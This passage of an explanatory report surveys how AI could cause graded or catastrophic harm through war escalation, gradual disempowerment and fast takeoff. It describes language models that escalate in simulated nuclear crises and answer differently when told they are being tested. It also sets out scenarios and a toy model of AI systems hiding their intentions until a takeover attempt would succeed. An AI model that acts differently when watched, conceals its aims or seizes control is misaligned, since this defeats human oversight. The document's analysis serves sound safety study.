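which is close to the historical value. If AI allows two doublings in the time that diplomats need for one attempt at a ceasefire, the exponent falls to 0.27, and the share of wars that grow at least tenfold rises from about 30% to 54%. Real wars are less regular, but the simulations by Clauset and colleagues point the same way. The version that best matched the sizes of wars between states let them escalate twice as often as civil wars. AI could also help diplomats, for instance by checking quickly whether troops have really withdrawn, and the exponent would not change if peacemaking sped up as much as fighting.

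A government might also start a war because it fears a rival's lead in AI. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a state that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now, because its rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later. Suppose a state would have a 50% chance of winning today but only 10% next year, and fighting would lose each side a tenth of what is at stake. Fighting today is worth 40% of the stakes. Next year the rival could get 80% by fighting, so it would leave the weaker state at most 20%. War becomes attractive when the expected drop in a state's chance of winning is greater than the share of the stakes that both sides together would lose by fighting. AI could cause a shift that large within a few years, and a government might attack even if its fears turned out to be wrong. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists the belief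 that the future is all-or-nothing among the ways AI could raise the stakes of great-power conflict.

Cheaper weapons would let more governments and armed groups start wars. With an exponent of 0.53, doubling the number of wars would make the largest war in a typical century about 3.7 times as large, even if AI made no single war worse. AI could also raise the upper limit on the size of a war by helping people design weapons such as engineered pathogens. Drones and other machines might save soldiers' lives, but governments may then find it easier to start a war and keep fighting.

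AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so states hide their missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. If AI could find most of these missiles by combining satellite images with other sensor data, their owner would have a reason to launch them early in a crisis or to let a computer decide when to launch. It isn't clear that AI will favour the side searching for missiles, since it can also help design decoys and hide submarines.

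Autonomous systems could start or widen a war by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An automated system in his place might have passed the warning on or acted on it, and a rival's automated system might then have responded to the Soviet preparations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But leaders could keep that promise and still base their decisions on assessments written by AI.

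### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play governments. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, each of five models played all eight invented nations in its own simulations. Over 14 turns, the models chose among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models.

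Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated longer crises between two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

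All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war. Most games went far beyond conventional war but stopped short of the worst outcome. This is not evidence that real nuclear wars would stop there, because a game ended once one side had clearly won.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that its training had taught it restraint, which gave way when the alternative was certain defeat. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. In these games, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack.

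Jensen and colleagues ran a simpler but much larger test, giving eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collecting about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but no model chose to use them in more than 2%. Averaged across the models, the combined rate of threats and use was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a government asked such a model only once, the advice it got could vary greatly by chance.

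The number of powers also matters. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), each player repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and a single attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by doing nothing while another player attacked. Peace was better for everyone than a mutual attack.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
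|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

More powers mean more chances for somebody to start a war, so the increase with three players does not have to mean that the models became more fearful. If the players had decided independently, adding a third with the same inclination to attack would have raised the rate from 65% to about 79%. The comparison is rough because some models attacked much more readily than others. The game did not measure how large a war would become, since any attack counted as war.

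These studies are poor evidence about what real governments would do. The many people in a government argue, delay, consult allies and fear for their families, whereas the models had only a description of an invented crisis and a list of options. The models' answers may reflect the Cold War strategy books and fiction in their training data. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that small changes to the scenario strongly affected the models.

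The studies are better evidence about the advice governments might get from AI, but even here models may respond differently when the prompt indicates that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. Developers who tested only with such a sentence would therefore underestimate how readily their models recommend war.

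### Could one power win outright?

The case for graded harm assumes that no power can defeat all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the first project to build AI far beyond human ability might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough for complete world domination. Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival. If AI capability doubles every two years, the leader's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, and the leader might be able to disarm the rival before the rival catches up.

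A large technical lead does not always bring domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, its public wanted peace, and it could not have occupied the Soviet Union. An AI that could build weapons, run factories and police a conquered population would remove some, but not all, of these obstacles. Rivals could also still threaten the leader with their existing nuclear weapons, unless AI had made those weapons useless.

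### Critch's account of multipolar failure

Competition could also end badly without a winner. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a future in which companies hand more and more of their management to AI because those that do grow faster. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and become too complex for people to understand or regulate. Each serves its own goals well, but together they use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and clean air. Humanity eventually dies out, although nobody planned it and no single company caused it.

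Critch mainly argues that the process does not depend on who takes part. If one company slows down out of caution, another takes its customers, so making a single AI system or company safer changes little. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguishes multi-agent risks, in which nobody can trace the harm to one party, from risks caused by a single AI system.

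The same pressure could affect armies. A general who approves every strike personally may lose to one who leaves the decision to machines, so each side has a reason to give its machines more authority as soon as the other does. A balance of power prevents one side from conquering the other, but people on both sides could still lose control of their own forces.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that Critch's story needs AI systems that fail to serve their owners. Shareholders and voters do not want to die, and AI that served them would warn them and help them negotiate limits. This objection is strong if the owners can reach enforceable agreements. But people have often seen an arms race coming and failed to stop it, and a warning from AI would not make a rival's promise more reliable. Compliance with limits on military AI would be especially hard to check. *AI Researchers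 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody can yet verify whether a rival's AI would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a way to stop any state from gaining a decisive lead. They call it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The three think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and they want governments to make it more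 stable by agreeing on which responses to expect and by building data centres far from cities.

If the plan worked, a limited harm such as a ruined data centre would replace the risk of permanent domination. Limited sabotage has some precedents. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, though it only delayed Iran's programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the fighting lasted 12 days. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so neither case shows how China or the United States would respond to an attack on its own territory.

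Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In a RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether rivals could agree on what counts as a bid for dominance and whether sabotage would reliably stop one. A breakthrough in AI may look like ordinary work inside a data centre, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A country can also deter a nuclear attack even if only a few of its missiles would survive, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes. If rivals noticed 70% of bids for dominance in time and stopped 70% of those, about half would still succeed.

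The plan could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. A government that believes its rival is close to a breakthrough has to strike before it can be sure, and it couldn't tell a false alarm from a real one. A rival that expects sabotage might hide its data centres or threaten nuclear retaliation for any attack on them. Supporters can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone approves, so it is better to have clear rules. That is a good argument for hotlines and agreed limits, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

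### What would keep conflict graded

Conflict among AI powers can stay graded only if no power gains a lead that lets it disarm the rest. Such a lead is less likely if AI progress is slow compared with the gaps between rivals, if ideas and skilled people move between countries, and if each power can still retaliate after an attack. Human governments must also keep command of their own forces, because otherwise nobody could accept a ceasefire. Governments kept that command in all the wars in the historical data, so those wars provide no evidence about what happens without it.

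Wars must also keep ending before they destroy everyone. The historical record supports this assumption for wars between human armies, since among the largest wars, fewer than one in three that reached any given size went on to become ten times as large. It gives much less support for wars with weapons that can kill most of humanity within hours. Even a limited war could weaken the other conditions, because a losing government has a strong reason to give its AI more freedom and to take risks it would refuse in peacetime.

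## Gradual loss of human control

People could also lose control of their societies without an attack, an accident or a war. *Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power, and that it could end in human extinction.

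People can make institutions serve them through explicit controls such as voting, strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more, though it is less visible. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and the consent of those they govern. A company or government that treats these people too badly eventually weakens itself. They argue that if AI did the work and the fighting, this restraint would disappear. The explicit controls would then weaken too, because many of them, such as strikes, work by withholding something the institution needs.

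### The economy, culture and the state

Most people get their money from jobs. Household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so what people want largely determines what companies produce. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but AI may be able to do those too. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would then lose business to those that did not. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for AI. Few people will train for a job they expect AI to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers could speed up the change by giving employers another reason to use AI.

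Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer through investments or government payments, but their share of the economy and their say in what it produces shrink towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't afford necessities, because businesses run by AI outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Wages might not signal either outcome in advance. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last.

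In their account of culture, ideas compete for human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them or with their society, which limited the harm it could do. AI can now write, recommend and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might spread without healthy human followers. Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is weak evidence that harmful ideas can spread without healthy human followers, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it fascinating.

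Governments extended schooling and voting rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. *Rentier states*, which live mainly on oil or other outside income, depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil income. Human soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas an automated force might not, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

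### How each weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only shifts the problem from one to the other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay an income to people who had lost their jobs. But citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their income, so it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. A government with the power to block manipulative AI content could also decide what people may hear. Giving voters more direct power would avoid that problem but make the government more vulnerable to whoever shapes public opinion.

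Institutions that influence one another can spread harm as easily as they correct it. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI have a similar incentive. People could lose control this way without anyone planning it. But governments did eventually restrict tobacco, after the harm had become obvious. The outcome with AI depends mainly on whether people's determination to regain influence grows faster than their ability to do so shrinks.

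### Christiano's earlier account

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described much of this six years earlier. One of its two parts is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is better at reducing the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime. As AI became more powerful, police forces could improve their figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and companies could increase profits by manipulating customers. Investors' shares would keep rising in value, but their advisers would mislead them about what their money was achieving. In this outcome, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would grow richer for a while, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

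The other part of Christiano's scenario ends with a "bang". Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, since performing well in training is a good way to get it. Such systems would behave well as long as doing so served that goal. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some would stop cooperating, the disruption would make others fail, and people would be unable to regain control. This could also happen without visible destruction, if automated forces ignored their generals' orders. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure before an irrecoverable one.

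People lose influence gradually in the whimper, whereas in the bang a partial loss suddenly becomes total. *Gradual Disempowerment* is closer to the whimper but makes a stronger claim. Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail at *intent alignment*, which means getting AI to try to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

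### Losing influence by degrees

This harm is graded because people can lose some influence and keep the rest. Employees may lose their bargaining power at work and still have a vote that counts. Young people looking for a first job may be affected years before senior managers are. The harm also doesn't require anyone to die. During the industrial revolution, as Kulveit and colleagues note, English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth, though many remained comfortable.

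Countries could also differ, with one keeping people in charge of its courts and ministries while its neighbour automates both. The cautious country could then fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be in the countries where people have the least influence. The differences between countries may therefore not last, and people could end up with very little influence worldwide.

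### A simple model of influence and recovery

Let h be human influence as a fraction of today's level, and let A be the share of tasks that AI does. Suppose that AI wears influence away in proportion to A, while political effort restores it:

dh/dt = e · h(1 − h) − kA · h

People try harder the more they have lost, which is the factor 1 − h, but their effort is only as strong as the influence they still have, which is the factor h. The constant e measures how effective politics is, and k how fast AI erodes influence. The two terms balance at

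h = 1 − kA/e

as long as kA is smaller than e. Otherwise influence slides to zero. Suppose k is 0.1 a year. If e is 0.2, people keep half their influence even when AI does everything. If e is only 0.08, they lose all of it once AI does 80% of tasks. Either way, a slightly larger role for AI means slightly less influence, so every level in between is possible.

The result changes if repairing one institution requires influence in another. A fair tax on AI companies, for example, needs both a responsive government and voters with reliable news. If people have half their former influence over each, their effort is only a quarter as strong. The recovery term becomes e · h²(1 − h), and the balance requires

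h(1 − h) = kA/e

The left side can't exceed ¼, so once kA/e passes that value, no level above zero is stable, and influence that had held at about half starts falling towards zero. This is a fold, like the one Scheffer and colleagues describe in lakes.

A third version adds a protection that works no matter how little influence people have and restores 1% of the lost influence each year. The table shows where influence settles if it starts at today's level, with k = 0.1 and e = 0.2.

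| Share of tasks AI does | Effort needs influence in one institution | Effort needs influence in two | Two institutions, plus the fixed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| 40% | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 66% |
| 60% | 70% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 11% |

When effort requires influence in two institutions, people end up with either at least half their influence or none. Even a weak protection makes outcomes between none and half possible again, provided it doesn't depend on the influence it is meant to protect.

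Human influence can seem stable at a middle level for a long time while it is still falling toward zero. If AI's share of tasks jumped to 60% in the version with two institutions and no protection, influence would fall to 60% of today's level in about 22 years. It would then take another 38 years to fall from 60% to 40%, because erosion and recovery almost cancel out in that range. People during those decades could reasonably believe the decline had stopped. If they cut AI's share to 40% of tasks while they still had half of today's influence, their influence would recover to 72%. If they waited until they had a quarter, the same cut would be too late to reverse the decline.

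All these numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues list where any tipping points lie as an open research question. The model also holds e constant, which may be too optimistic. Christiano compared delegating to AI with hiring 100 billion employees (AXRP podcast, 2021). Once they do nearly all the work, people have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. In the model, e would then shrink as A grew. But e could also grow, because a scandal can unite people who had ignored a slow decline. Critics complain that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance.

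### Are people handing decisions to AI?

Kulveit and colleagues would like to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. The available figures are less direct. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which users gave its chatbot Claude a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reported a shift back towards collaboration in November 2025, when 52% of conversations were collaborative and 45% were automated, a broader category than complete tasks. PPC Land gives a collaborative share of 53% for February 2026.

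These percentages are shares of conversations and are not weighted by what is at stake, so a request to tidy a spreadsheet counts as much as a request to decide whom to fire. The percentages also cover people typing to a chatbot, whereas companies that connect their own software to the models automate more.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more worrying kinds of dependence in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used AI to rate each conversation for its potential to give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over personal decisions. For each kind, the potential was rated severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic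 messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and later regretted it.

Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data come from conversations that users chose to rate, so the trend could reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more favorably than average, which is a problem if developers train models to win approval.

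*Who's in Charge?* counts people as disempowered if their beliefs are false or if their judgements and actions don't reflect their own values. This differs from gradual disempowerment, although two of the paper's authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Someone who thinks clearly but whose work and vote no longer matter would not count. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be connected, because teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it.

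Supervision inside companies is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled again. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly supervise AI through other software. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the agents, and reading everything may be unnecessary, just as managers don't need to read every email their staff send.

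### Labour's share of income

If people are becoming less necessary to the economy, a smaller share of income should go to workers, and in the United States this is happening. Labor's share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). This series, which begins in 1947, measures pay and benefits as a fraction of what businesses outside farming produce (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). The Commerce Department instead measures workers' share of all income in the economy. That share fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

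It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The labour share had been falling since about 2000, long before companies used chatbots. Pay can also rise while the labour share falls, if profits rise faster. As a measure of influence, the labour share can overstate or understate what workers have lost. Workers who own stock through a pension fund receive some of the profits, so they lose less than the figure suggests. But employees who approved whatever AI recommended would still draw salaries, so the labour share would not show that they had stopped making decisions.

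Interviews suggest that job seekers are affected before current employees. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers spoke to people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic itself has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical jobs. People who are never hired can't strike or bargain with an employer, so this loss meets little resistance. The interviews can't show how large the loss is, because 58 companies that chose to use Claude don't represent the whole economy.

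### Can chatbots change what people believe?

Voters keep little real control if AI decides what they think. AI can be very persuasive in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed British policies with either an AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved opinions about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli finds no sign of similar effects outside studies, even though every political campaign can use these models.

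*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from November 2026 in which 3,160 people used one of three chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, one was an ordinary chatbot, and one was an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes the gap was smaller, with the open conversation having about 11 times the effect (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations).

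Kalla and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change its users' politics within weeks. It is weaker evidence about culture as a whole, because it changed one chatbot and left people's news, friends and entertainment as they were. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI producing most of these for decades. A 1-point shift could also decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way.

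Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, people who change their minds after hearing a good argument are still deciding for themselves, so a large effect on people's views does not always mean they have lost influence.

### Objections and replies

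One objection is that people would still have legal control. Shareholders could dismiss a board that ignored them, and voters could elect a government that restricted AI. Pensioners and children contribute little labour, yet governments spend heavily on both. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a state with a large outside income can still answer to its citizens.

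One reply to this objection is that legal rights matter only if someone enforces them. Christiano's misled investors keep their shares, and generals whose forces ignore them keep their rank, but neither group has control. Pensioners are protected partly because they have working relatives and because voters and officials expect to grow old themselves. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work, so it doesn't show how a state that needed neither would treat them. The objection does show that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that created them, perhaps long enough for people to write new protections. But law would provide the model's fixed protection only if courts and police enforced it for people who could no longer put pressure on them.

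Another objection is that AI that served its users would defend their interests. Christiano argued in reply to Critch that such AI would warn people and help them negotiate limits, and that argument also applies here. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that could represent people and keep up with AI competitors.

Good advice to each individual can still add up to a bad result for everyone. If every company's AI correctly warns its owner that keeping human staff will bankrupt the firm, only an agreement or a law can save the jobs, and both depend on the influence that people are losing. Rich companies could also afford better AI than the workers they negotiate with. This objection is still serious, because AI that served people loyally without needing anything in return would be the kind of protection that keeps human influence from falling to zero. But the objection depends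 on someone continuing to pay for such AI and on users being able to tell loyalty from flattery.

Finally, people could lose influence without becoming worse off. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030, and in its fastest-growth scenarios society is far wealthier even though knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. Many people already defer willingly to doctors and pilots. If AI governed better than people do, people might be healthier, safer and richer than anyone is today.

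Kulveit and colleagues accept that living standards might not fall in relative disempowerment, but they still consider it an enormous loss because humanity could no longer choose what to do with its resources. That is a moral judgement, and someone who cares only about welfare can reject it. They also argue, on practical grounds, that people without influence would be well off only as long as those in control wanted them to be, and could do little if AI-run businesses began competing with them for land and energy. Unlike patients, who can change doctors, a population that had lost all its influence could not change its government.

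## How the speed of AI progress changes the range of harm

The speed of AI progress affects how much damage misuse, accidents and conflict can do, though fast progress is not a harm in itself. If AI improves slowly, weak systems could cause limited disasters years before stronger ones arrive, which would give people time to respond. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, there may be no limited disasters to learn from.

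### Slow and fast takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts reports Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) instead defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its usual growth of about 3% a year, world output takes more than 20 years to double. Even in a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, world output would grow faster than ever before.

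Christiano gives an example in a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and human output stays at 1. If AI output triples every year, the total doubles from 2 to 4 in the year after AI output reaches 1. The total also roughly doubled over the previous four years, which puts this case on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only a third of human output. By then the total has grown by only a third in four years, so takeoff is fast.

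Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40% or 50%, with most of the increase in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. A continuous takeoff can still be very quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

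### The first critical failure

In Christiano's case for slow takeoff, someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one, because the worse one is easier to build. It would be almost as useful, in war as well as in business, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Most technologies that attract heavy investment have improved gradually, and nuclear weapons are the biggest exception.

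Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts the first premise and rejects the second. In his written debate with Christiano (2021), he argues that a system can have 95% of its successor's technology and almost none of the successor's effect. His example is chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He expects the economy to grow at about its normal rate until everyone dies quite suddenly.

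Christiano thinks chimpanzees are a poor comparison. Evolution never selected them for doing science or building things, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should increase more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that this is a reason AI might differ from evolution, but does not show that it will. Evolution found a fairly small change in brain design that brought a huge range of abilities at once, so such changes exist and AI developers could come across one.

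Yudkowsky's other argument would matter even if takeoff were slow. He argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that developers have to get AI's goals right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake. Developers can study weaker systems beforehand, but the lessons may not carry over. An AI that has no chance of overpowering its developers may behave well for that reason alone. A correction that stops a weak model from deceiving people may fail in a stronger one, and a rapid gain in ability could bring many new problems at once.

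In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that there is only one critical try but denies that people can learn nothing useful before it. He argues that researchers can deliberately produce deception in weak models and test remedies. He also expects AI that speeds up the development of more capable AI to speed up research on making it safe. But he accepts that a catastrophe could take the form of an abrupt AI "coup", and that companies can build profitable products without solving the safety problem, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it.

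The two accounts make different predictions about intermediate disasters:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The world just before the most dangerous AI | Weaker AI has already changed it drastically | Economic growth is still close to normal |
| Limited disasters involving weaker AI | Probable, given how much weaker AI can do | Possible, but not a necessary stage |
| Failed attempts by AI to take control | Possible, though the first serious attempt may succeed | Very unlikely, because a capable AI waits until it expects to win |
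| Lessons from earlier failures | Useful, if people act on them | Unreliable for the systems that matter most |

A million deaths from a pathogen that someone made with AI's help would be consistent with both Christiano's account and Yudkowsky's. A serious but failed attempt by an AI to escape human control would be much better evidence for Christiano's, because such a failure is unlikely under Yudkowsky's.

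### How steady progress can produce a sudden change

Small, steady improvements in how reliably an AI performs each step can greatly increase its chance of completing a long task. Suppose an attack has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole attack 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

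For a period, attacks still sometimes work and often fail, and the failures can serve as warnings. For the chance of completing the attack to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step must fall from about 2.3% to 0.1%, which takes about four and a half halvings. This period lasts more than two years if the error rate halves every six months, but only four or five months if it halves every month.

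An AI that hides its intentions could remove the warnings altogether. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95% of what its actions mean would do nothing suspicious, because it might be discovered, while one certain it could conceal everything would attack. Its behaviour would therefore change suddenly even if its ability to conceal grew gradually.

How much warning people get depends on what the AI would lose by acting too soon. Suppose an AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and continued obedience at 0.9. It tries to take control only when its chance of success is above 90%, so fewer than one in ten first attempts would fail. If it values obedience at only 0.2, it acts as soon as its chance of success passes 20%, and almost four in five first attempts would fail. A world with many different AI systems would probably contain some that were impatient or misjudged their chances, and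 their failures would give people warning about the others.

Christiano adds that developers train AI to do impressive things, which works against any system that hides its abilities. This is a good reason to expect people to see what AI can do, but a weaker reason to expect them to know what it would choose to do, because a system could do every assigned task as well as possible and still behave differently once it had more power.

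Sudden change can also happen without deception. Steady pressure can push an institution past a tipping point, as nutrients do to the lakes that Scheffer and colleagues describe.

### How much harm can happen before society responds?

Suppose that the largest harm AI can do doubles every d months, and that society takes L months to respond after harm first passes $1 billion. The worst harm before the response is then

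$1 billion × 2^(L/d)

If the response takes a year, this is $2 billion when d is 12 months and $64 billion when d is 2 months. Only the ratio of L to d matters, so halving the response time has the same effect as halving the speed of AI progress.

The formula assumes that a disaster happens as soon as AI can cause one. Suppose instead that disasters come at random, m months apart on average, and that each is as large as AI then allows. While AI's potential for harm keeps doubling, the chance that the first disaster above $1 billion costs at least x billion is

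P(first disaster ≥ x) = x^(−d/(m ln 2))

The cost of the first disaster follows a power law, and faster progress makes the tail heavier. If disasters happen once a year on average, shortening the doubling time d from 12 months to 2 months lowers the tail exponent from 1.44 to 0.24. The chance that the first disaster costs at least $100 billion then rises from 0.1% to 33%.

The next table shows the same process from $1 billion to $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, with one disaster a year on average. The last three columns are for the case in which nobody responds.

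| Doubling time (d) | Worst harm before a 12-month response | Time from $1 billion to $100 trillion | Average number of disasters on the way | Chance of no disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $2 billion | 16.6 years | 16.6 | almost 0 |
| 6 months | $4 billion | 8.3 years | 8.3 | 0.02% |
| 2 months | $64 billion | 2.8 years | 2.8 | 6% |
| 1 month | $4.1 trillion | 1.4 years | 1.4 | 25% |

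Slow progress therefore leads to more partial disasters if people do nothing about them. It is safer only because it gives people time to respond after the first one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly argues that a slow takeoff is probably better overall but not in every respect, because AI would cause massive economic and social change before it reached superhuman ability.

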